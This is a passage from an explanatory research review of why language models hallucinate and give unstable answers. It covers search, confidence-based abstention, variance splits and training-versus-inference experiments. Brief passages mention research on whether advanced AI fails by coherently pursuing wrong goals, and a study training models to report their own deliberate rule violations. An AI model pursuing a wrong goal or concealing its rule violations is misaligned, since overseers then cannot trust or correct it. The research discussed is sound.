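On the research questions, search greatly reduced citations to wrong or nonexistent sources, but many claims still weren't supported by the source cited. Without search, Opus cited a wrong or nonexistent source for 38.6% of claims and GPT-5.2 did so for 28.1%. With search, the rates fell to 7.0% and 6.4%. But even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. For example, one response correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although SimpleQA requires answers that don't change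 over time.

Search returned links to research papers, but the models could not open PDF files from those links, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A developer could fix this fault in the tools without retraining the models. Fan and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources also matters, since Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers. That would help explain why GPT-5.2 did better than Opus without search but worse with it.

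HalluHard also allows a rough comparison between changing the harness and changing the model, and both reduced hallucination. Search lowered the average hallucination rate by 30 points for Opus and 16 for GPT-5.2. Without search, the rate was 26 points lower for GPT-5.2 (58.8%) than for the older and smaller GPT-5-nano (85.1%), and thinking lowered GPT-5.2's rate by another 5 points. Temperature made little difference.

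Google's FACTS benchmark gives a similar picture for shorter answers. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports these scores:

| Model | Questions answered from memory | Questions answered with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so the differences between them do not measure the effect of search. Still, the models are 46 points apart when answering from memory and only 11 points apart with search, as one would expect if looking facts up compensates for not having stored them.

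Checking sources early should also help later in a conversation, because removing a false reference before the next turn would stop the model from copying it. In HalluHard's three domains with citations, hallucination rates tended to rise from turn to turn, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. In programming, the rates fell over the conversation, probably because the requests narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

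### A controller needs a signal of error

How well control works depends largely on what the software can measure. Code can count bullet points if the instruction is to write exactly three, and the harness can run a program's tests if the task is to repair it. In both cases, the software has what it needs to check the output. This helps explain why the control view is most convincing for context drift, where the original instruction is still on record and software can repeat it or check the output against it.

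Some measurements of drift miss what matters. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026) defines a drift score as

D_t = (e_t + e_(t−1) + … + e_(t−H+1)) ÷ H

*e* measures how much the evidence at each step differs from what the system predicted, and *H* is the number of recent steps in the average. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can do it while the system runs. But suppose a legal assistant slips from Ontario law to New York law and then finds the New York cases it predicted. The score stays low despite the slip because the predictions are accurate. The paper therefore adds a second measure, the distance between the system's current internal state and its state at the start of the task, but uses it only to evaluate the system, not to steer it.

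For factual questions, the correct answer lies outside the system. A search can supply it if the fact is online and the model reads the source correctly. Otherwise the controller has to rely on the model's own confidence, and Yona and colleagues argue in their May 2026 paper that this signal is too weak to eliminate hallucination.

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC scores, which measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, most scores fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

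Their figures fit a 5% target measured against all questions, including those the model declines. On that reading, 1,000 questions would turn out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Decline when confidence is low | 360 | 50 | 590 |

Even after this loss of correct answers, 50 of the 410 remaining answers are wrong, or about one in eight. The model would lose fewer correct answers if it could better distinguish them from wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would discard about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches that level on questions that depend heavily on knowledge.

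They call this shortfall the discrimination gap and conjecture that it may be fundamental, but the evidence does not establish that. Some of the AUROC scores come from old models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. The two-answer method that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5 removed about 68% of its wrong answers and only 14% of its right ones, a much better result than the simulation's. Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate on AA-Omniscience is also encouraging, but it doesn't show that the gap has closed, because it doesn't measure how many correct answers Carbon withheld.

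Better detectors might also find a stronger signal inside the model, as the classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained on hidden states did. Yona and colleagues think this is worth pursuing but doubt that a single internal marker of truth covers all rare facts, because existing detectors often fail on new kinds of question. They also cite an attempt to train models to report their own errors, which worked for deliberate rule violations but not for hallucinations. That would make sense if the model has no internal record of its mistakes.

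A smaller experiment in HalluHard suggests that the signal is weakest for real but obscure items. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others made up. The models tended to decline questions about the made-up items but answer wrongly about the obscure ones. The researchers attribute this to the few traces an obscure item leaves in the training data, which are enough to encourage an answer but not enough to get it right. If so, a controller that relies on familiarity will do best on questions about things that don't exist, which users seldom ask.

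### Expressing uncertainty and deciding when to search

As a remedy, Yona and colleagues propose that a model should match the confidence of its wording to how likely it is to repeat the answer, rather than choose only between answering and abstaining. They call this faithful uncertainty. For example, the model should say "I am not sure" when it might well give a different answer if asked again.

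Suppose a well-calibrated model assigns 60% confidence to each of 100 answers. If it withholds them all, the user loses 60 correct answers. If it states them all flatly, the user gets 40 errors that look like facts. If it hedges them suitably, the user gets all 100 as possibilities to check, but the answers are no more accurate and the user still has to find out which 40 are wrong.

The same signal could tell an agent when to search. Yona and colleagues point out that search removes the need to store every fact but creates a control problem: the agent must decide when to look something up and what to believe if a web page contradicts its own answer. They cite evidence that current search agents handle this badly and search far more often than necessary. An agent with a good search engine can still score well on a benchmark, so this weakness may appear only when the search fails.

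With such a confidence signal, the model could look up the 590 of the simulation's 1,000 questions that it would have declined. If search gives the right answer 90% of the time, the model would end with 891 right and 109 wrong. Searching for everything would give 900 right and 100 wrong, so the signal avoids 41% of the searches while lowering accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Even a weak detector becomes useful this way, because a false alarm now triggers an unnecessary search instead of discarding a correct answer.

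But in 50 of those 109 errors, the model never looked up the answer because it was confident. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and see no remedy except giving the model more knowledge. In a product, however, the developer can require a search whenever an error would be dangerous, such as for a drug dose, however confident the model is. This rule is cruder than relying on the model's uncertainty, but it catches errors that uncertainty cannot reveal, including the self-consistent ones that Tan and colleagues found in larger models.

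Faithful uncertainty also depends on training, even though a controller would use it at inference. Base models' training text contains little hedging, so developers would have to teach it through fine-tuning. The training examples are fixed, but the right amount of doubt depends on the model's knowledge at that moment. If an example teaches "I don't know" for a fact the model has learned, it teaches false uncertainty. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, instead of using its actual confidence. Post-training often makes models overconfident, which damages the signal the controller would rely on.

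### Detecting trouble while the model writes

Most of these checks examine a finished answer. A controller could act sooner if it could detect a failure while the model was still writing. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tested whether token probabilities give such a warning. At each step *t*, they calculate

I_t = D_t + H_t

*H_t* is the entropy of the probabilities for the next token, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. *D_t* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those probabilities and the ones at the previous step. It is zero if the two are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, if they have no tokens in common. An answer's instability score is the highest value of *I* in that answer.

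*D* can be high when nothing is wrong. After "New", a model may be almost certain that the next token is "York", and then almost certain that "City" follows. The probabilities change almost completely between the two steps, but the sentence is fine. The score is useful only if its peak differs between right and wrong answers.

On GSM8K, a set of elementary math problems, the score separated wrong answers from right ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. It also predicted failure on HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from several supplied passages. Long answers have more chances to produce a high peak, so Chen and colleagues also calculated the score from the first 50 tokens alone. Unlike semantic entropy, their method needs only one answer, but they tested it only on models with up to 8 billion weights.

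The timing of the peak also matters. After an early peak, models often recovered and reached the right answer, while late peaks of similar height more often ended in failure. A controller that stopped the model at every peak would therefore interrupt some successful corrections. It is also difficult to classify a peak as early or late during generation, because the length of the remaining answer is unknown. Chen and colleagues present their score as a way to diagnose failures and do not use it to correct them.

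Whether a controller should step in early also depends on how hard it is to bring a model back once it has gone off course. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes measuring this as a ratio:

A = resistance to leaving a mode of behavior ÷ resistance to entering it

If the ratio is well above 1, a nudge that could have kept the model on task will be too weak to return it there, so prevention is worth some false alarms. If the ratio is close to 1, a controller can wait for clearer evidence before intervening. Kelly proposes the ratio as a test but has not measured it.

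## How is the variation in a model's answers divided among its sources?

Statisticians can divide the variation in a model's answers exactly into parts due to the questions, the wording of the prompts, the choice of model and chance differences between runs. But the shares depend heavily on which questions, prompts and models the tester picked. If prompts explain 36% of the variance in one test, they could explain almost none of it in a different test of the same models.

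### Splitting the variance of right and wrong answers

Suppose a model answers a set of questions (called items) under several phrasings, several times per phrasing. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the mean. If the model is right on a share *P* of all attempts, the variance is *P* × (1 − *P*), which is highest, at 0.25, when the model is right half the time.

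The law of total variance splits this number. Within any one item, the average of the squared scores equals the variance of the scores plus the square of their mean. Averaging that over all items and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

total variance = variance of the item averages + average variance within an item

Scores within an item differ because of the phrasing and because of chance. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, apply the law twice to separate these, which gives

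total variance = item component + prompt component + run component

The item component is the variance of the items' average scores. It is large when the model nearly always gets some items right and others wrong. The prompt component is how much an item's average score varies from one phrasing to another, averaged over all items. The run component is the average of p × (1 − p), where *p* is the chance of a right answer to one item under one phrasing.

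In a small example, a model has these chances of answering correctly:

| | First phrasing | Second phrasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Item 2 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The model is right 75% of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. It splits as follows:

- Item: the two item averages, 1 and 0.5, are each 0.25 away from the overall mean of 0.75, so the component is 0.25² = 0.0625.
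- Prompt: item 1 contributes nothing. For item 2, each phrasing is 0.4 away from the item's average, which gives 0.16. The average over the two items is 0.08.
- Run: item 1 again contributes nothing. For item 2, p × (1 − p) is 0.09 under either phrasing, and the average over all four combinations is 0.045.

The three add up to 0.1875. Items account for 33% of the variance, prompts for 43% and runs for 24%.

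The prompt component has two parts. Changing to the second phrasing lowers the average score from 95% to 55%, and this general difference accounts for half of the 0.08. The other half is an interaction, which means the effect of the phrasing depends on the item. Here, the second phrasing sharply lowers the score on item 2 but does not change the score on item 1. A developer can remove a general difference by choosing the better phrasing. But if one phrasing suited half of the questions and another suited the rest, choosing one phrasing for all of them would not help.

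### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

With real data, researchers usually estimate these components by fitting a linear mixed-effects model, which treats the prompts in a test as a sample from a larger population of possible prompts. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, used the form

score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + model–prompt interaction + remainder

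Each effect's share is its variance divided by the sum of all the variances. The remainder covers differences between runs of one model on one prompt, caused by random sampling and by factors such as server load.

Haase and colleagues asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, to think of uses for a plastic bottle. Each model answered ten prompts 100 times each, for a total of 12,000 responses. An automated system rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and a response's score was the average over its ideas. They also counted the ideas in each response, a measure psychologists call fluency.

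| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model–prompt interaction | 12.07% | About 10.8% (by subtraction) |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

There is no item component, because there was only one task.

The 36% for prompts mostly shows the effect of instructions, so it does not measure output instability. Most of the prompts that raised originality asked for something different from the basic prompt. One told the model to avoid generic ideas, and another told it that it was the most creative person on the planet. Four other prompts made only small changes to the basic one, such as rewording it or adding spelling mistakes, and Haase and colleagues found that these scored about the same as the original.

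None of the prompts asked for a particular number of ideas, so the 4% for fluency does not show that prompts cannot control how many a model gives. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave more than 150 on average and Gemini 3 Pro gave 13.7, which explains why the choice of model accounts for the largest share of the variation. A prompt that asked for exactly 20 ideas would probably have produced very different percentages.

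The scoring also helps explain why the run share is lower for originality than for the number of ideas. A response's originality score was the mean over its ideas, of which there were about 48 on average, so ideas that happened to score high or low largely cancelled out, which doesn't happen in a count. If the researchers had asked for one idea at a time, chance would probably have explained much more of the variation in originality.

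The interaction arises because models respond differently to the same instruction. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second for originality on every prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first when told it was the most creative person on the planet, but as low as 11th on other prompts. If someone compared the two models using one prompt and one response from each, the result could depend heavily on which prompt they chose and which responses they happened to get.

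Haase and colleagues ran each model with its provider's default settings, including the temperature, so the model share reflects several choices made at inference as well as the weights, and is not the share due to training alone. They chose the defaults because these match what users get, and they acknowledge that the design cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the settings.

### Typos, extra spaces and quotation marks

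Romanou and colleagues come closer to measuring instability, because they changed prompts in ways that should not change the answer. They applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. These included adding typos or extra spaces, splitting and merging words, putting quotation marks around the prompt, giving the model a persona and paraphrasing the question. A judge model checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest changes and found only five that removed information needed for the answer.

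Prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models, which came from the Llama and Qwen families. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 the share was lower, but still above a quarter. Some of the drops in accuracy were large:

| Model | Change to the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Typos | 74.0% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Runs of extra spaces | 78.6% | 72.2% |
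| Llama 3.1 8B | Quotation marks around the prompt | 43.5% | 21.9% |

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Paraphrasing did much less harm, as most models lost about a point or less, although GPT-5 lost up to 5.7 points.

These figures depend on how heavily the researchers altered the text. Their default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, a higher rate than most people's typing, and accuracy fell further as they added more typos. The changes can also cause failures that have little to do with understanding. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, splitting words in the prompt led models to copy the broken words into their code, as in "return numbe r", so the programs didn't run. Word-level changes as a group cut Qwen3 32B's HumanEval score from 37.2% to 0.9%.

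A more basic problem is that Romanou and colleagues ran each item only once under each phrasing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right regardless of the wording. The true prompt component is zero, but with one run per phrasing, the model will get some versions right and others wrong, and the phrasing will seem to be responsible. In the two-item example above, a tester who tried many phrasings of both kinds once each would put the prompt share at about 67% instead of 43%, because that share would include the run component. Romanou and colleagues recognize this and describe their prompt shares as upper limits.

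They argue that run-to-run variation should be small when decoding is nearly deterministic, and they ran Opus at temperature zero. However, a temperature of zero can itself inflate the prompt component. Suppose a model hesitates between two options, giving the right one a probability of 51% under one phrasing and 49% under another. When it samples at a temperature of 1, the phrasing hardly matters, and almost all the variance is between runs. At temperature zero the model is always right under one phrasing and always wrong under the other:

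| | Prompt component | Run component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.0001 | 0.2499 | 0.25 |
| Temperature 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The phrasing shifts the model's probabilities by the same two points in both cases. So a large prompt component at temperature zero can mean that phrasing has a strong effect, or that the top answers were almost equally probable and any small change could change the output.

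### Noise from questions and noise from answers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a simpler split for a practical purpose, which is to tell whether one model really outperforms another:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance is the item component. It matters because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions, and a different sample might have changed which model scored higher. Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Repeating a test and averaging the results reduces prediction variance but not data variance. Reducing data variance requires more questions.

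Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two models are compared on the same questions. For a single model, data noise can be larger. If a model gets one question right 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its data variance, which comes from differences between the questions, is 0.16. Its prediction variance, which comes from randomness in its answers, is only 0.09. If a second model has the same chances, the shared difficulty cancels and the expected difference between the models is zero on both questions, so the data variance of the difference is also zero. The prediction variance of the difference is 0.18, because each model's answers vary independently.

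Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so the cancellation works well in practice. HumanEval has 164 questions. If two models each get about half of them right and are tested separately, their scores have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. When Wang compares models question by question and averages repeated answers, differences of 2 to 4 points are enough.

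The split depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise dominated at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. For a single model, the total variance is P × (1 − P), where P is accuracy, so it stays the same if accuracy does. In that case, lowering the temperature only moves variance from the runs to the questions, because the model gets a hard question right always or never rather than on some attempts.

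### Why the shares change from one test to another

The same model can produce very different shares on different tests. The table starts with the two-item example and changes only the test:

| Test | Item | Prompt | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.0625 (33%) | 0.08 (43%) | 0.045 (24%) |
| Second phrasing replaced by one that works as well as the first | 0.0025 (5%) | 0 | 0.045 (95%) |
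| Two items added that the model always gets wrong | 0.172 (73%) | 0.04 (17%) | 0.0225 (10%) |

Replacing the bad phrasing raises the run share from 24% to 95%, although the run component stays at 0.045. Adding questions the model cannot answer makes both prompts and chance look unimportant. Comparing the components is therefore safer than comparing their percentages, though the components also depend on the mix of questions.

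In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers score transcripts of 1,946 calls between companies and financial analysts. The models rated 13 qualities, such as how positive the managers sounded, at temperature zero. On average, the models' agreement about which transcripts scored higher explained 34.4% of the variance. Another 33.4% came from some models giving consistently higher scores than others, and the remaining 32.2% came from differences between models that varied from one transcript to another.

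Those averages cover a wide range. The transcripts explained 74% of the variance for positive or negative tone, but only 4% for a measure of specificity. The models, transcripts and temperature were the same, so the difference came from what the researchers asked. The specificity measure had the most explicit rule, which was to count the names, dates, amounts and similar details and divide by the number of words. Boustanifar and Mansouri had expected a clear rule to produce the most agreement, but it produced the least, perhaps because language models have difficulty counting words in a long text.

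Some of the apparent variation in a model's answers also comes from the people or models that grade them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines safety ratings in which three language models judged whether other models' replies were acceptable. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular replies for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

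Messing's percentages are not comparable with those of Haase and colleagues, because they describe the variance of an average score instead of a single response. For a test with *N* items, *V* prompts and *R* runs of each combination, and a single model or judge, the main terms are

variance of the average = item variance ÷ N + general prompt variance ÷ V + run variance ÷ (N × V × R) + interactions

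With 200 items, four prompts and eight runs, averaging divides the run variance by 6,400 but the general prompt variance by only 4. Chance differences between runs can therefore be large in individual answers but nearly vanish from the average. In the safety ratings, they made up less than 0.5% of the average's variance.

The formula also shows why adding questions does not remove every error. If a tester uses only one prompt and one judge, more questions give a more precise estimate of the result with that prompt and judge, but other prompts or judges may give a different result. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. With 2,000 matches, 95% confidence intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time.

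On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Messing found that prompts explained only 2.7% of the variance, whereas Romanou and colleagues attributed more than half of it to prompts. Averaging and the single run per phrasing each explain part of the gap, but the prompts also differed. Messing used four clean versions of the instructions, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth version, which Messing excluded, left out the request to answer with a letter, so many responses ran too long and got cut off. Including it and marking the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%, so the share depends partly on which prompts are counted as asking the same thing.

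Estimates from a few prompts or models are also very imprecise. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial based on simulated ratings of language learners' replies, uses three models to estimate the variance between models at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Haase and colleagues report a much narrower interval, 35.8% to 37.1%, for the effect of prompts on originality, but they calculated it by resampling the 100 responses to each of their ten prompts. The interval therefore reflects how precisely they measured those ten prompts and provides little information about prompts in general.

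Rerunning a single model does not reveal these other sources. In the tutorial's data, five runs of the same model with the same prompt agreed closely, and run-to-run variation made up only 6.7% of the total. A larger share, 9.5%, came from differences between models in which replies they rated higher.

Even the label "run" can mean different things. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of instability in reasoning, attributes only 0.6% of the variance between models to repetition, far below the 10.56% and 33.70% that Haase and colleagues found. But its repeat effect measures whether one whole run scored higher than another, so it would be zero for the spatial-reasoning test described earlier, where 20 answers changed but the score stayed the same. *ReasonBENCH* includes such changes in the unexplained remainder, which is 26.7% of the variance.

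### Consistent and inconsistent errors

None of these components shows how far a model is from the truth. A model that gives the same false answer to every question on every run has no variance at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore divide error instead:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Researchers want to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

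For a multiple-choice question, an answer can be a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The average answer is then the share of runs in which the model chose each option. One way to measure error is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's list and the correct list. If the right answer is A, it works out like this:

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance ÷ error |
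|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| B 90%, A 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 10% |
| B, C and D 30% each, A 10% | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.8 | 40% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the ratio in the last column error-incoherence. For a whole test, they add up the variance over all questions and divide the sum by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value near 1 means its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent. Their main results use Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Dongre and colleagues applied to drift, but the Brier score gave the same pattern.

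Most of the paper's experiments used at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, these came from ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples for each set. The paper's "variance" therefore combines variation between prompts with variation between runs of the same prompt, which the earlier split treats separately.

The clearest pattern is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They found this pattern when they sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so this alone doesn't show that length matters.

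To reduce that problem, they split the samples for each question at the median length. Responses with longer reasoning were still more inconsistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. But a model may reason for longer on some attempts because no answer is clearly more likely than the others, which would also make its answers inconsistent. Another result fits this explanation. When they raised the amount of reasoning allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, whereas it should have risen if length itself caused the inconsistency. A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, likewise argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

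The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depends on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so the errors became somewhat less consistent, although this trend was noisy. The pattern for easy questions resembles Tan and colleagues' results on self-consistent errors.

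Averaging several answers, which researchers call ensembling, reduces only the variance. With *E* independent answers,

error = bias² + variance ÷ E

Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, drawing 320 answers to each science question and averaging up to 32 at a time. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias did not change. In the table above, averaging 32 answers would reduce the error from 0.2 to about 0.026 for the model that is right 90% of the time, but only from 1.8 to about 1.63 for the model that chooses B 90% of the time. Ensembling works well when a model errs occasionally, but it hardly helps when the model consistently favors a wrong answer. It is also difficult to use with agents, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually cannot start again.

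Error-incoherence has the awkward property that a more accurate model can score higher, as the last row of the table shows. A model that is wrong one time in ten has a ratio of 90%, while one that is always wrong has a ratio of zero. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM objects that a high ratio is no reassurance about a model's goals, and that by this standard a rock is extremely coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied to a critic that the overall error rate is separate from variance's contribution to it, and that developers work on reducing the error rate. That is a fair defense of the measure, but readers need both numbers, because error-incoherence can rise even when a model improves greatly.

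The ratio also doesn't show why answers differ. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the ratio lumps together failures with different causes and remedies. A model could be inconsistent because it lacks a fact, or because an early mistake made the rest of a long calculation wrong. Both would count as variance, though search might fix the first problem and better checking the second.

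### Does variation between runs come from inference?

Training affects the run component even though the weights are the same in every run, so this component can't be treated as the share of variation that inference causes. Each run draws from a distribution that training shaped, so the weights can explain how much runs differ, though not why the fourth run differed from the third. The same applies to the variance in Hägele and colleagues' formula. They keep the model fixed and vary only the context and the random draws, whereas in most statistics textbooks the variance term measures how much predictions change when someone retrains the model.

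Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 60% before post-training and 95% afterwards. Its run variance on that question would be:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.24 | 0 |
| After post-training | 0.0475 | 0 |

Setting the temperature to zero removes all the variance from either version. Post-training alone removes 80% of the original variance of 0.24, with decoding unchanged at a temperature of 1. That original variance can't be divided into training and inference shares, because it took both an uncertain model and a random draw to produce it.

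Training has a large effect on how much a model's answers vary. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among at each step. Post-training typically reduced this by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines how models choose a number from a range. Given 30 numbers, Gemma 2 2B's base model chose fairly close to randomly. Its most likely choice, 20, had a probability of 5.0%, compared with 3.3% if all the numbers were equally likely. Instruction tuning made the choices less varied in every pair of models tested, and some models ended up giving the same number every time. Decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens had a small effect by comparison.

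Context also affects how much a model's answers vary. When researchers began a base model's answer with a few words in the style of an assistant, its branching factor dropped quickly. The weights were unchanged, but the opening led the model into a kind of text for which it already had fewer likely continuations. Similarly, the unreliability that Laban and colleagues measured in long conversations appears at inference and depends on the context, but how strongly a model reacts to that context comes from its training.

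Low variation between runs is not necessarily a sign that training has made a model more accurate. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, where the right answer is A 60% of the time, training teaches the model to choose A every time. The variance then changes as follows:

| | Item component | Run component | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples A 60% of the time | 0.0096 | 0.24 | 52% |
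| Always chooses A | 0.24 | 0 | 60% |

Nearly all the variation is now between questions rather than between runs. The model looks perfectly stable, but it is still wrong on 40% of the questions and can no longer get any of those right by luck. Setting the temperature to zero without changing the weights would produce exactly the same numbers.

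## What experiment would separate training causes from inference causes?

The most informative experiment would train several copies of a model that differ in one respect, run every copy under the same set of decoding, context and control conditions, and compare how often each combination fails. This would show how much each change matters when everything else stays the same. It would not show what percentage of failures comes from training and what percentage from inference, because many failures disappear when either one changes. Researchers have done parts of this experiment, mostly on small models and mostly to study factual errors.

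### What counts as a cause

A factor causes a failure if changing only that factor changes how often the failure occurs. By this definition, training and inference both cause hallucinations. When Kaplan and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning, the number of known facts a model got wrong also changed. In the test with incomplete web pages, adding one instruction made models invent far fewer of the missing values.

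Whether something causes an error depends on what it is compared with. Sampling at a temperature of 1 instead of zero can cause an error on one question and prevent an error on another.

Holding everything else fixed is hard. For example, asking a model to reason before it answers adds text to its context but also gives it more computation. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) recommends comparing such a change with a sham version that uses the same amount of computation, and stating in advance which result would count against each explanation. The repeated "Let me think." that Gekhman and colleagues used was a sham of this kind.

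### Why a remedy does not reveal the origin

Developers can sometimes fix a fault at a different stage from the one where it began, so a successful remedy doesn't establish the cause. For example, search at inference can supply a birthday that was missing from the pretraining data. Training can also remedy a fault that arises at inference. When Sinha, Arun and colleagues wrote mistakes into the context, those mistakes caused further errors, but models trained to think largely avoided them.

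Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied a failure that either training or inference could explain. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many models recommend walking, although the car must be there to be washed. In a larger test, models had to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description containing one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

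Hu and colleagues trace this failure to pretraining text, which often links short distances with walking, although it looks like an inference failure because the model has the facts and doesn't use them.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, express the idea as a product. Under their assumptions, the odds of the right answer over the wrong one are proportional to

(frequency of the right association in training ÷ frequency of the misleading one) × (how strongly the question evokes the right association ÷ how strongly it evokes the misleading one)

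Suppose the odds of a right answer depend only on how common each association is in training and how strongly the question evokes it. The misleading association is four times as common in training, but the question evokes the right one twice as strongly. The odds are then ¼ × 2 = ½, so the model is right a third of the time. We could raise the odds to 2 by rewording the question so that it evokes the right association eight times as strongly, or by retraining the model on text in which both associations are equally common. Either change would make the model right two-thirds of the time, so we can't tell from the improvement which factor caused the errors.

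Tong and colleagues tested both factors by measuring how strongly a model preferred one answer over another, measured as the difference in average log-probability per token. On the questions about scientists, blanking out one keyword shifted this preference by about 0.45 when the model's answer had been wrong and 0.50 when it had been right. They also invented 50 pairs of people and varied how often the training text linked each person with a fact that both shared, while keeping the test prompts the same. As the imbalance went from zero to its maximum, its effect on the preference grew from 0.03 to 0.23 in a Qwen 2.5 model, from almost nothing to 0.06 in Llama 3.2, and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3.

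This is good evidence that the frequency of an association in training can change which answer a model gives. But Tong and colleagues gave finished models extra training and updated only their last four blocks of layers, so the experiment doesn't show how many everyday hallucinations come from imbalances in the original pretraining.

### Crossing training with inference

A crossed design runs every trained model under every inference condition. For example, an experimenter could prepare two versions of the same text collection, one of which repeats certain facts more often, and pretrain a model on each version from five random seeds. The ten models would answer the same questions at two temperatures, with two arrangements of the context, and with and without a program that checks the output. That makes eight inference conditions and 80 combinations of model and condition. The experimenter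 would measure instability by repeating and rewording the questions, and drift by running long conversations.

The smallest crossed design has two training versions and two inference conditions. The error rates in this example are invented:

| | Without control structure | With control structure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 15% |
| Better training | 20% | 10% |

Together, the two changes remove 30 percentage points of error. How much of that belongs to each depends on which one comes first:

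| Order | Credit for training | Credit for control |
|---|---|---|
| Training, then control | 20 points | 10 points |
| Control, then training | 5 points | 25 points |
| Average of the two orders | 12.5 points | 17.5 points |
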